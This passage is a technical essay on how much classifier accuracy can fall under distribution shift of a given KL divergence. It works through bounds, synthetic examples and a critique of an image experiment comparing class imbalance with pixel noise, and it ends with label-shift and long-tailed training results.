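The product a(1 − a) is largest at a = ½, where the right-hand side becomes Pinsker's √(KL/2). Pinsker's inequality therefore gives every classifier the bound for one that is right half the time. A classifier that is right more often can lose less accuracy from a small shift. With an accuracy of 97.7%, a KL of 0.001 nats can lower accuracy by at most 0.7 points, while Pinsker's formula allows 2.2. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, makes the same comparison for confidence intervals, where the unsimplified kl is much tighter if the error rate is close to zero.

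The inequality also works in reverse, giving the smallest KL that could bring accuracy down to a given level. For a classifier that starts at 97.7%:

| Accuracy after the shift | Smallest KL that permits it (nats) | Same, from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0125 | 0.0015 |
| 90% | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 80% | 0.275 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| 0% | 3.78 | 1.91 |

Above 3.78 nats, neither formula rules out any outcome. The earlier upper bound on the KL for image noise as strong as the noise already present was 7,698 nats. If the actual KL were near that figure, the formulas would put no limit on the accuracy loss.

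The kl cap is the tightest possible if you know only the KL and the old accuracy, because some shift always reaches it. That shift multiplies the probability of every example the model gets wrong by (1 − a′)/(1 − a), and the probability of every example it gets right by a′/a. The density ratio then has only two values, and the full KL equals kl(a′‖a). Any other shift with the same effect on accuracy also changes the mix of examples within the errors or within the correct answers, which adds to the KL without changing accuracy.

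If a classifier's true error rate P(E) is exactly zero, any shift with finite KL divergence keeps Q(E) at zero too, so accuracy stays at 100%. But a classifier that makes no mistakes on 1,000 test images could still have a true error rate of about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit), and a shift of 0.293 nats could then lower its accuracy to 89%.

### Eight shifts compared

A small example shows how widely accuracy loss can vary at a given divergence. Two equally common classes have two-dimensional inputs, with the first class centred at (−2, 0) and the second at (2, 0). Each class is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both directions. The classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, so it errs when an example lies more than two standard deviations from its class's centre in the direction of the other class. Its accuracy is therefore 97.7%.

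All but the last of these shifts have a joint KL of 0.293 nats:

| Shift | KL (nats) | TV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes move 0.77 along the second axis | 0.293 | 0.298 | 97.7% |
| Class frequencies go from 50/50 to about 86/14 | 0.293 | 0.363 | 97.7% |
| Both classes move 0.77 the same way along the first axis | 0.293 | 0.298 | 94.4% |
| The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.40 in both directions | 0.293 | 0.245 | 92.3% |
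| The classes move 0.77 towards each other | 0.293 | 0.298 | 89.1% |
| The classes move 0.77 apart | 0.293 | 0.298 | 99.7% |
| Every error becomes 9.1 times as common | 0.293 | 0.185 | 79.2% |
| Every error disappears | 0.023 | 0.023 | 100% |

Moving the distribution by δ in any direction gives a KL of δ²/2, so a KL of 0.293 corresponds to δ = √(2 × 0.293) = 0.77. For the wider spread, the formula for added noise with two coordinates gives a KL of r − 1 − ln r, where r is the ratio of variances. This equals 0.293 at r = 1.97, or a standard deviation of 1.40.

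Moving both classes along the second axis doesn't change accuracy because the classifier doesn't use that coordinate. Changing the class frequencies doesn't change it either, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two classes' recalls, and both are 97.7%. When both classes move the same way along the first axis, one gets closer to the boundary and its recall drops to 89.1%, while the other gets further away and its recall rises to 99.7%, so the average falls to 94.4%.

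In the worst case, accuracy falls to 79.2%, whereas Pinsker's inequality alone would allow it to fall to about 59%. Total variation (TV) is also a poor predictor of accuracy loss here. The change in class frequencies has the largest TV in the table but doesn't reduce accuracy. The worst case has the smallest TV of the seven shifts with equal KL, but all the probability it moves goes into the error region.

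A shift can remove every error with very little divergence. Restricting P to the examples that the classifier gets right gives a distribution whose KL divergence from P is −ln 0.977 = 0.023 nats. A shift of the same size that makes errors more common could lower accuracy to 93.9%.

The same calculation also gives a wide range for the hospitals. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time in every class. If only the class frequencies change, its accuracy stays at 80%. But if we know only that the KL divergence is 0.297 nats, and not what kind of shift occurred, its accuracy could be as low as 45%.

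### Measuring KL on fewer variables

Computing KL on a summary of each example, instead of the full example, can tighten the cap on accuracy loss without further assumptions. The argument depends only on whether the classifier was right, so it works for any summary that still determines this, such as the predicted and true labels, or the classifier's internal features together with the true label.

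In the two-axis example, KL needs to be measured only on the first coordinate and the label. The move along the second axis then has a KL of zero, so the cap correctly rules out any accuracy loss. The KL of the wider spread falls by half, to 0.147 nats, which raises the lowest accuracy the cap permits from 79.2% to 85.9%. The true accuracy is 92.3%. Measuring KL this way can tighten the cap far more for grainy images.

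### Worst cases over a KL ball

The distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ form a KL ball of radius ρ around P. Worst-case evaluation finds a model's highest average loss on any distribution in the ball. Distributionally robust optimization trains the model to minimize that loss.

The search over distributions looks hopeless but reduces to one dimension. The worst distribution is always an exponential tilt of the original (provided that the relevant averages are finite):

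q(z) ∝ p(z) e^{λ × loss(z)}

where λ ≥ 0 grows with the radius. An example's probability increases with its loss, and examples with equal losses get equal factors. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, called the 0–1 loss, the tilt gives all errors the same extra weight. In the two-axis example λ is 2.42, so each error gains a factor of e^2.42, about 11, relative to each correct answer.

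Other losses produce very different worst cases. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that for a normal distribution and a loss that is linear in z, the tilt moves the mean and keeps the covariance. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H₂ Synthesis* (2026) applies the method to designing controllers that must handle random disturbances. The loss there is quadratic, and the worst disturbance is still normal with mean zero, but it has a wider spread in the directions that increase the loss most. The loss alone determines which kind of shift the analysis guards against, and that kind may not be likely in practice.

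Somebody also has to choose the radius, and few people have an intuition for whether to expect 0.1 nats or 1. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem around. The user names an unacceptable level of performance y, and the method finds the smallest KL that could produce it. They call this the stability of the system:

I(y) = max over λ of { λy − ln E_P[e^{λ × cost}] }

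For the 0–1 loss, I(y) is the binary KL divergence between the unacceptable error rate and the current one, so the second column of the accuracy table above lists stabilities. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also finds stability measures easier to interpret than the worst case over a ball of distributions chosen in advance.

Stability also determines how likely a high average loss is to occur by chance. If we draw m examples from the original distribution, the probability that their average loss reaches y is roughly e^(−m × I(y)). For the two-axis classifier, the probability of reaching a 20.8% error rate on 100 such examples is on the order of e^(−29), less than one in a trillion.

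### The objection that the ball is too wide

Worst-case evaluation has a serious weakness with 0–1 loss because the result depends only on the radius and the ordinary error rate. For a given radius, two classifiers with 97.7% accuracy get the same worst case, even if one makes its mistakes on blurred images and the other on elderly patients.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove the general result that ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. A training method that minimised worst-case error perfectly would therefore return the best classifier for the original distribution. In practice, people train with a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss. Hu and colleagues show that robust training then amounts to ordinary training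 with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They argue that the approach is too pessimistic, partly because the divergence ball includes too many kinds of shift.

Robust training can still help in some cases. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) sets a tolerated loss above a baseline and limits how fast the loss can rise past that level as KL grows. In tests with changed class frequencies, a model trained with a 10% tolerance got worse as KL grew, much like one trained the ordinary way, while a model with a 50% tolerance showed no noticeable decline. This does not contradict the theorem of Hu and colleagues, because minimising a smooth loss in a new way can produce a different classifier, which may happen to suit the shift.

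This pessimism can also make prediction intervals too wide. In *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) used a model trained on white wines to predict the quality of red wines. They wanted intervals that would contain the true score 90% of the time. Intervals that weren't corrected for the shift contained it too rarely. Intervals based on the worst case in a KL ball, with its radius set to an estimate of the actual KL, contained it far more often than necessary and were extremely wide.

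Their remedy still considers only shifts within the given divergence, but excludes implausible ones. They estimate the density ratio from unlabelled data and assume that, even if the estimated values are wrong, they correctly rank inputs from those that become relatively rarer to those that become relatively more common. With this restriction, the intervals reached 90% coverage without becoming much wider, but the guarantee now depends on the ranking being correct.

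Another option is to restrict which variables may shift. Suppose half of all patients are under 60 and the model's error rate is 1% for them and 3.55% for the older half. Overall accuracy is 97.7%, as before. If only the age mix can change, a KL divergence of 0.293 nats allows the share of patients under 60 to fall from 50% to about 14%, which lowers accuracy to 96.8%. Without the restriction, the same divergence allows accuracy to fall to 79.2%.

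Namkoong and colleagues apply this idea to predicting who uses healthcare. A gradient-boosted tree model and a random forest had nearly identical accuracy on data from 2015, but their accuracy differed sharply in later years. The 0–1 loss cannot distinguish such models. Replacing it with the expected error given the variables that might shift makes the measure depend on where each model's mistakes lie. In their experiments, the designs with the highest stability performed well across a range of shifts.

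*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) has the user specify which conditional distribution may change, such as that of one lab result given another. The method then searches for the subpopulation on which the model does worst, while keeping the distribution of the conditioning variable fixed. If every variable may change, it selects the examples with the highest expected loss.

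A KL ball is too narrow in one respect, though, because it can only reweight what already occurs under P. A ball of any finite radius therefore leaves out the scanner's logo, or noise in pixels that never varied. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, to define a minimal harmful perturbation that covers both corrupted data and changes in the mix of subpopulations. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities and never exceeds 1. Its bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss on data from P and no access to the model's internals, and the paper applies it to networks as large as those trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of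 photographs. The bound covers inputs that never occur under P, but like the KL ball it assumes the shift falls where it does the most harm.

### A tiny KL can hide rare extremes

A small KL divergence limits the loss in average accuracy, but it limits the loss for small groups much less. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare condition, and a shift affecting only them makes the classifier get all their X-rays wrong. If the classifier was 97.7% accurate for this group before the shift, the KL can be as small as 0.01 × 3.78 = 0.038 nats. Overall accuracy falls by about one percentage point, while accuracy for the group falls to zero.

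For the most extreme cases, KL gives no protection at all. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study how to forecast an AI system's worst failures. They give each input a risk score that measures how close the system comes to failing, and try to predict from a small sample the score that only one deployment input in N exceeds. They prove that, for any tolerance κ and any gap D, however small the one and large the other, there are two distributions of scores that satisfy all of the following once N is large enough:

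- their KL is at most κ
- their Wasserstein distance is at most κ
- their one-in-N scores differ by at least D

The proof constructs an example. Let the evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that one in N exceeds ln N. The deployment distribution is the same, except that a fraction 2/N of its inputs come from a copy moved up by ln N + D. At least two inputs in N then score above ln N + D, so the one-in-N score is at least that high. The KL, however, is at most

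(3/N) ln(1 + 2e^D)

When N is one million and D is 10, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, while the KL divergence is at most 0.00003 nats. Only two in a million inputs are new, so any classifier's overall accuracy could change by at most 0.0002 percentage points.

Schwarzer and Niekum add that not every forecast fails for this reason, because a sufficiently cautious one could still be high enough. They also show that if scores above any high threshold are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in evaluation, the score that one input in N exceeds in deployment is no higher than the score that one in ρN exceeds in evaluation. With ρ = 10 in the example, the one-in-a-million deployment score could be at most 16.1. Checking this condition requires data from the tail or an assumption about it.

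### When the bounds do not apply

The caps must be calculated from the joint KL, because the KL of the inputs or the labels alone can be far too small. Suppose the two classes in the two-axis example swap places, so that each class now has the inputs the other used to have. The overall distribution of inputs is unchanged, so KL(x) is zero, and both classes are still equally common, so KL(y) is zero too. But accuracy drops from 97.7% to 2.3%. The joint KL is 8 nats, all of it in KL(y|x), and detecting it requires labelled deployment data.

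A guarantee also requires an upper limit on KL, and samples alone can't provide one, because they may miss a rare kind of image that makes the true KL infinite. So with an estimate of 0.293 nats, we can say only that accuracy is at least 79.2% if the true KL is no higher than the estimate.

The bounds apply to one fixed classifier evaluated on two distributions. They don't apply to two classifiers trained on different data, because each has its own error region. In the two-axis example, the fixed classifier loses no accuracy when class frequencies go from 50/50 to 86/14. But a new classifier trained on the 86/14 mix can lose accuracy on balanced data. The best rule for that mix moves the boundary 0.46 towards the rarer class, which lowers accuracy on balanced data by 1.2 points, to 96.6%. Pinsker's inequality and the kl cap don't limit this loss, which depends on how the learning method responds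 to the data. They also don't limit the results of Khorasani and colleagues, who applied the shifts to the training data.

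## The experiment comparing class imbalance with input noise

The bounds on accuracy loss allow two shifts with the same KL divergence to affect accuracy very differently. Khorasani and colleagues tried to demonstrate this on realistic images by training networks on images with skewed class frequencies or added noise. They concluded that class imbalance barely affects accuracy at KL values where noise is catastrophic. The accuracies they report differ greatly, but the KL values in their tables measure only differences in class frequencies, so the experiment did not compare the two kinds of shift at the same divergence.

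### A synthetic world with known densities

Nobody knows the true distribution of real photographs, so the researchers used images generated by a model whose densities they could calculate. They started with AFHQ, a set of about 15,000 photographs of the faces of cats, dogs and wild animals, and trained TarFlow, a recent normalizing flow, to model each of these three classes separately. A flow gives the density p(x|y) of any image x within a class y, and it can also run in reverse to turn random numbers from a standard normal distribution into a new image. The researchers then froze the flows, generated 50,000 labelled images from them, and treated the flows' distributions as the true distributions of images in each class.

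In that world, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class for a given image:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) π_y / Σ_k p(x|k) π_k

where π_y is the frequency of class y. The best possible classifier picks the most probable class each time, and the researchers calculate that it would be right 99.77% of the time. The three classes therefore hardly overlap.

The paper calls these probabilities exact, meaning exact for the artificial world, not for real animals. For the AFHQ model, they may not be exact even in that world, because the appendix mentions a "smoothing temperature" of 500. If the term has its usual meaning, the researchers divided the log-densities by 500 before applying Bayes' rule, which makes the probabilities much less extreme than the exact ones.

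The generated images are also smoother than photographs, with 56–69% as much variance in fine texture. Khorasani and colleagues consider this acceptable because their classifiers rely mainly on shapes and body parts, but it matters more in a test of pixel noise, which acts on fine texture. They also report 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of real images have a generated image within a threshold distance. But they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those same distances, so the result would be about 90% for any generator.

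### How they shifted the training data

Each run of the shift experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a class mix, such as 70/20/10, and draw 5,000 generated images at random in roughly those proportions.
2. In the noise runs, add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and clip the result to the allowed range of −1 to 1.
3. Set aside 1,000 of these images for validation and train a classifier on the other 4,000 for 40 passes. The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on the ImageNet photographs and given a new final layer for the three classes.
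4. Test the classifier on 2,000 balanced images without added noise, the same ones in every run.

The researchers ran each setting with three random seeds. Noise with σ = 0.15 has a standard deviation of about 19 levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

Because the shift is in the training data, the first hospital's X-rays in the hospital example would be skewed or grainy, and the second's would be balanced and clean. Hospitals more often worry about the reverse, where a model trained on good images is used on bad ones.

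Each setting also produces a different classifier, so the earlier bounds do not limit how far test accuracy can fall from one setting to another. The KL values below use the paper's direction, KL(training‖test), unless stated otherwise.

### Accuracy in the ten settings

| Training data | Label KL (nats) | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no added noise | 0.0001 | 98.20 | 97.67 ± 0.10 |
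| 40/35/25 | 0.018 | 98.10 | 97.58 ± 0.10 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.070 | 98.40 | 97.45 ± 0.13 |
| 60/25/15 | 0.158 | 98.70 | 97.40 ± 0.09 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.293 | 98.80 | 97.38 ± 0.20 |
| Balanced, σ = 0.05 | 0.0001 | 98.13 | 97.58 ± 0.12 |
| Balanced, σ = 0.10 | 0.0001 | 98.00 | 95.70 ± 0.87 |
| Balanced, σ = 0.15 | 0.0001 | 98.03 | 76.92 ± 13.02 |
| 50/30/20, σ = 0.05 | 0.070 | 98.80 | 97.03 ± 0.38 |
| 70/20/10, σ = 0.10 | 0.293 | 99.27 | 95.65 ± 1.03 |

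The figures after ± are standard deviations over the three seeds. Validation images have the same class mix and noise as the training images.

Class imbalance had very little effect. Training on the 70/20/10 mix lowered test accuracy by 0.28 points, which is five or six images out of 2,000. Even the rarest class had about 400 training images, and other experiments in the same paper reached 92–96% accuracy with only 100 training images in total.

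However, an average can hide a larger loss in one class, and the researchers do not report recall for each class. If recall were perfect for two of the three classes, an accuracy of 97.38% on balanced data would mean a recall of 92.1% for the third. The 70/20/10 classifiers also did better on their own mix (98.80%) than on the balanced one (97.38%). This gap was 1.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for the classifiers trained on balanced data.

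The effect of noise rose steeply with its strength. Noise at σ = 0.05 lowered accuracy by 0.08 points, the same as the mildest imbalance, and noise at σ = 0.10 lowered it by about 2. At σ = 0.15 the average drop was 20.75 points, but the three runs differed so much that another three seeds could easily give an average drop of 10 points or 30. The three accuracies had a mean of 76.92 and a standard deviation of 13.02, so the highest must lie between 84.4 and 92.0 and the lowest between 61.9 and 69.4. Every run therefore lost at least 5.7 points.

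### The reported KL leaves out the noise

Khorasani and colleagues write in the main text that noise with σ = 0.15 produces a "comparable KL divergence" to the imbalance, whose KL ranges from 0.018 to 0.293 nats. They write that the flows let them calculate this divergence exactly, by evaluating each image's density under both distributions.

The researchers describe a different calculation in their appendix. They report the label KL, which they computed from only the class counts of the shifted training set. They note that the label KL is insensitive to noise when the classes stay balanced, so they also report σ.

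The imbalance runs are pure label shift, so their label KL equals their joint KL. In the noise runs, the label KL is 0.000127 nats at all three strengths, the same as in the unshifted baseline. It is slightly above zero because the class counts are never perfectly equal.

The claim of a 20-point accuracy difference at equal KL fails even on the paper's own numbers. The recorded KL of the σ = 0.15 runs is about 140 times smaller than that of the mildest imbalance. The only noisy runs with a recorded KL of 0.293 combine σ = 0.10 with the 70/20/10 mix, and all of that KL comes from the imbalance. Their accuracy was 95.65%, against 97.38% for the same mix without noise. The largest difference at equal recorded KL is therefore 1.7 points.

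The flows could not easily have supplied the missing figure. They give the density of any image under the clean distribution, but KL also requires its density under the noisy one. That density is an average over all the clean images that noise could have turned into this one:

p_noisy(x′) = ∫ p(x) × (density of the noise x′ − x) dx

The images have 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, so the integral is over 196,608 dimensions. Clipping also complicates the calculation because it gives many noisy pixels a value of exactly −1 or 1. A flow's density assigns zero probability to any exact value, so the KL from the flow's distribution would be infinite. The KL can be finite if the clean images went through the same clipping, as their stored range suggests.

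The abstract of *What Lies Beneath the Curve?* in a later listing for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, contains the same claim as the February version. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues had promised to release their code "soon", but as of early December 2026 there appeared to be no public code and no published reply to the paper.

### Rebuilding the regression

Khorasani and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict the drop in accuracy from KL. Its R² was 0.042, which means that KL accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy drops. They concluded that "aggregate divergence does not predict robustness".

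The published tables are enough to check which KL went into this regression. There are ten settings with three runs each, or 30 runs. The individual results are not public, but R² depends only on three sums, and the tabled means and standard deviations nearly determine them. With x for the label KL and y for the drop in accuracy in points:

| Sum over 30 runs | Between settings | Within settings | Total |
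|---|---|---|---|
| Squared deviations of x | 0.3760 | 0.0005 | 0.3765 |
| Squared deviations of y | 1,109.9 | 343.2 | 1,453.1 |
| Products of the two deviations | −4.78 | between −0.03 and 0.03 | about −4.78 |

R² is the square of the last total divided by the product of the other two:

R² ≈ 4.78² / (0.3765 × 1,453.1) ≈ 0.042

The pairing of results within each setting is unknown, but any pairing gives a value between 0.041 and 0.042. The match is good evidence that the researchers used the label KL as the predictor, though this reconstruction doesn't confirm it. The reconstruction also assumes that they used n − 1 in their standard deviations, as is usual for a sample. Using n would give 0.037.

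The reconstructed line has a slope of −4.78/0.3765, or −12.7 points per nat, so a larger KL goes with a smaller loss of accuracy. This trend is not meaningful, because it comes almost entirely from the three σ = 0.15 runs, which combine the worst accuracy with a recorded KL near zero. Without them, the slope is positive, at 1.9 points per nat.

Class frequencies cannot predict the harm from noise, because the noise does not change them, and the low R² reflects this. The regression did not include the full divergence, so the low R² does not show that the full divergence is a poor predictor.

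### How large was the noise shift?

The accuracies alone put a floor under the missing KL. The σ = 0.15 classifiers were right on 98.03% of noisy validation images and 76.92% of clean test images. This compares the same classifiers on two distributions, so the binary KL bound applies:

KL(noisy‖clean) ≥ 0.9803 ln(0.9803/0.7692) + 0.0197 ln(0.0197/0.2308) = 0.19 nats

The lower bound still holds when we use accuracies averaged over three classifiers, because averaging can only lower it. Moving both accuracies two standard errors closer together would reduce the bound to about 0.15 nats. In the opposite direction, KL(clean‖noisy), the bound is 0.38 nats. The true KL is therefore at least 1,000 times the recorded value of 0.0001.

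These floors are probably far too low, because they are based only on whether the classifier was right. A rule that detects the noise itself would give a better floor. If it flagged 99% of noisy images and only one clean image in 1,000, the KL would have to be at least 6.8 nats. Such a rule should be easy to build, because each image has 196,608 noisy values and the clean images are unusually smooth.

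For an upper limit, there is the pixel-noise formula, (d/2)(r − 1 − ln r). Here d is 196,608, and the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of t = 0.07 to the images when training the flow. If the generated images keep that noise, then r = 1 + σ²/0.07², and the limits are:

| Added noise σ | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Loss of test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,600 | 0.08 |
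| 0.10 | 91,000 | 1.97 |
| 0.15 | 282,000 | 20.75 |

The formula behind these limits is idealised. TarFlow comes with a procedure that removes noise from images after generation. If Khorasani and colleagues used it, their clean images have less noise than the formula assumes, and the true KL could be higher than these limits.

The KL of the σ = 0.15 shift could thus be anywhere from 0.19 to about 280,000 nats. That range includes 0.293 nats, the KL of the strongest imbalance, but nothing in the paper suggests that the two shifts have equal KL. The noise is easy to spot, which suggests that its KL is much higher.

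The results would mean something different if the true KL of each noisy setting were equal to its upper limit. Repeating the regression with these values gives an R² of about 0.69. A predictor with one value per setting could reach at most 0.76, because the rest of the variation is between seeds. KL would then look like a good predictor of harm in this experiment, although the σ = 0.15 runs would again dominate the fit. The noise would have done more damage than the imbalance, but it would also have been a far larger shift.

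Those same limits also give some support to the paper's broader point. If the σ = 0.05 noise really has a KL in the thousands of nats, it is an enormous shift that does almost no harm, so a large KL can come with either a trivial or a severe loss of accuracy. But this would be an example of harmless noise, which is the opposite of the paper's headline.

### Did the noise destroy the features?

The validation results do not fit Khorasani and colleagues' explanation of their result, which is that imbalance leaves the images within each class intact, while noise corrupts them, "destroying the features that classifiers depend on". Classifiers trained on σ = 0.15 images were right on 98.03% of new images with the same noise, compared with 98.20% for classifiers trained and validated on clean images. If the noise had destroyed the features that separate cats from dogs, no classifier could do so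 well on noisy images.

Classifiers trained only on noisy images learned to tell the animals apart in a way that worked on noisy images but often failed on clean ones. One possible cause is batch normalization, a step in which ResNet-50 rescales its internal values using averages collected during training. Noise changes those averages, so they may be wrong for clean images. The experiment did not test this or any other mechanism.

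If a scanner destroys information, the hospital needs a better scanner. But if the information is still there and the classifier handles it badly, retraining or adjusting the classifier could recover most of the accuracy. The validation results suggest that the classifier is the problem here.

The direction of the shift also limits how far the result applies to a hospital with a noisy scanner. The experiment did not test classifiers trained on clean images and used on noisy ones. Those classifiers might lose more or less accuracy than the ones it tested.

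### What the results support

The accuracy measurements themselves are useful. A seven-to-one imbalance in the training data did little harm to accuracy when the three classes were easy to separate, the network was pretrained and the rarest class had hundreds of images. This may well not hold if the classes overlap more or the rarest class has only a handful of images.

Among the noise runs, accuracy fell further as the noise increased, so within this kind of shift, size was informative. The relationship was far from proportional, though. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and raising it to 0.15 lowered accuracy by another 19.

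The two combined settings show no clear interaction between imbalance and noise. Adding the 70/20/10 imbalance to σ = 0.10 noise changed accuracy from 95.70% to 95.65%. Adding the 50/30/20 imbalance to σ = 0.05 noise lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, compared with 0.22 points on clean images, but three seeds are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

The general claim that the kind of shift can matter more than its size is still correct. Calculations for the two-axis classifier prove it, since its accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 99.7% under shifts that all had a joint KL of 0.293 nats. The image experiment, however, does not provide evidence that noise is more harmful than imbalance at the same joint KL.

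### A fairer test

One way to match the divergences is to weaken the noise. According to the pixel formula, noise with the same KL as the 70/20/10 mix (0.293 nats) would have σ of about 0.0035, less than half of one brightness level. The σ = 0.05 noise, which lowered accuracy by 0.08 points, is 14 times stronger. The formula gives only an upper limit on the KL, so the true match might be somewhat stronger than σ = 0.0035. But if the limit is close to the true KL, noise and imbalance would both be almost harmless at 0.293 nats, and the imbalance could even be the worse of the two.

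Another way is to add strong noise to only some of the training images. Suppose 27.7% of them get σ = 0.15 noise and the rest stay clean. The training distribution then gives every event at least 72.3% of its probability under the clean test distribution, so

KL(test‖training) ≤ −ln 0.723 = 0.324 nats

The KL is very close to this limit if noisy images are easy to recognise, because hardly any could then be mistaken for clean ones. The 70/20/10 mix also has a KL of 0.324 nats, measured in the same direction, so the two shifts match without the need to estimate a density. About 2,900 of the 4,000 training images would still be clean, so accuracy seems unlikely to fall to 77%, though it would take running the experiment to find out.

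The KL values match only in the direction KL(test‖training), so a fair comparison has to choose a direction before matching them. In the paper's direction, KL(training‖test), the partly noisy set could still have a KL of tens of thousands of nats, because the average would include images that are almost impossible under the clean distribution.

Neither design covers the usual situation, where the deployment data change but the trained classifier does not. Researchers could use the flows to test this. A flow is reversible, so the KL between two sets of generated images equals the KL between the random numbers that produced them. As in the two-axis example, shifting the mean of the random numbers by 0.77 gives a KL of about 0.297 nats within each class, the same as changing the deployment mix from balanced to 70/20/10. Researchers could generate altered images with a known joint KL this way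 and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the skewed mix.

The direction of the move would matter a great deal. In 196,608 dimensions, a typical point lies about 443 from the centre, so a move of 0.77 in a random direction might change nothing noticeable to a person or a classifier. The researchers would need to try many directions, including some chosen to cause as many errors as possible. They could check the results against the binary KL bound. The bound implies that a shift of 0.297 nats cannot lower a classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to below about 79%, so a result of 77% at that KL would mean that something had gone wrong with the measurement.

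Any of these tests would need more than three seeds if the results varied as much as they did at σ = 0.15. With a standard deviation of 13 points, reducing the standard error of the average to 3 points takes about 19 runs. Reporting the recall of each class would also show whether recall fell for the rarest class while the average stayed stable.

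## When changed class frequencies reduce accuracy

Under label shift, the images within each class keep their distribution, so a fixed classifier keeps its recall for every class. Only the weights in the average change, which gives an exact rule:

accuracy under Q − accuracy under P = Σ_y ( Q(y) − P(y) ) × recall of class y

Accuracy falls when classes the classifier recognises poorly become more common and classes it recognises well become less common. If recall is the same for every class, accuracy stays the same however large the KL divergence between the label distributions is.

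The rule also limits the change. The classes that become more common gain a total frequency equal to the total variation distance (TV) between the two class mixes, and the other classes lose the same total. At worst, the whole gain goes to the class with the lowest recall and the whole loss comes from the class with the highest, so

change in accuracy ≤ (highest recall − lowest recall) × TV

### Two classifiers, one divergence

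Suppose one classifier has recalls of 98%, 97% and 98% for normal X-rays, pneumonia and other diseases, and another has recalls of 95%, 80% and 50%. Both start on balanced data. Each of the three shifted mixes below has a KL of 0.297 nats and a TV of 0.367:

| Normal / pneumonia / other (%) | Accuracy with recalls 98/97/98% | Accuracy with recalls 95/80/50% |
|---|---|---|
| balanced | 97.7% | 75.0% |
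| 70/20/10 | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| 20/70/10 | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| 10/20/70 | 97.8% | 60.5% |

The accuracy of the classifier with similar recalls changes by less than half a percentage point. The other classifier's accuracy rises by 12.5 points if normal X-rays become common and falls by 14.5 if other diseases become common. Without the label-shift assumption, a KL divergence of 0.297 nats would allow accuracy as low as about 79% for the first classifier and 38.5% for the second.

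Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that accuracy under label shift cannot drop below the lowest class recall. It equals that recall only if every example belongs to that class. For the weaker classifier the minimum is 50%, and reaching it from a balanced mix takes a label KL of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

Typical changes in class frequencies reduce accuracy much less than the general bounds allow. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random class mixes for a set of object photographs and a set of Yelp reviews, and the observed errors were well within their worst-case limits. They explain the gap by noting that random mixes may miss the worst one and that their limits also cover every other kind of shift of the same size.

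Changed class frequencies can still have a large effect on accuracy. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* tested classifiers on 30 medical imaging tasks. Accuracy changed by as much as 18 points when a balanced test set was replaced with skewed ones, in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

Using the rule requires knowing the recall for each class, and the rarest classes have the least data for measuring it. If a classifier correctly labels 24 of the 30 test images in a class, its recall for that class is 80%, give or take 14 points.

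### Imbalance in the training data

Training on a skewed mix produces a different classifier, so the rule no longer applies. The new classifier may favour the common classes for ambiguous images, as the two-axis classifier did when its boundary moved towards the rarer class. The training data may also contain too few examples of a rare class for the classifier to learn what that class looks like.

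Neither effect did much harm in the experiment by Khorasani and colleagues, with its three easily separated classes. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, studied a much harder case, CIFAR-100-LT. This benchmark takes 100 classes of small photographs and thins them out progressively, so that the first class keeps 500 training images and the last keeps only a few. The test set stays balanced, with 100 images per class. Yuan trained a small network from scratch, with three random seeds:

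| Largest to smallest class | Images in smallest class | Training images in total | Label KL (nats) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 49 | 19,572 | 0.22 | 56.6% |
| 50:1 | 9 | 12,607 | 0.59 | 44.1% |
| 100:1 | 5 | 10,847 | 0.79 | 39.7% |

The KL divergence between the balanced test set and the skewed training set is calculated from the class sizes. In the direction that Khorasani and colleagues use, it is about 0.6 nats for the 100:1 set, roughly twice the value for their strongest imbalance.

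At 100:1, accuracy was 66.7% for classes with more than 100 training images, 38.4% for those with 21 to 100, and 10.8% for those with 20 or fewer. Imbalance clearly hurt accuracy here, but the table does not isolate its effect, because the total number of training images also falls as imbalance increases, and Yuan did not train on a balanced set of the same size.

Yuan tried showing the classifier every class equally often, by picking a class at random and then an image from that class. At 100:1, overall accuracy dropped to 34.0%, and accuracy on the rarest classes fell slightly, to 9.2%. This suggests that the classifier's tendency to favour common classes is not the only problem. With this method, each of the five images in the smallest class comes up about 22 times in every pass through the data. Yuan attributes the poor results to the network memorising these few images instead of learning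 what the class looks like.

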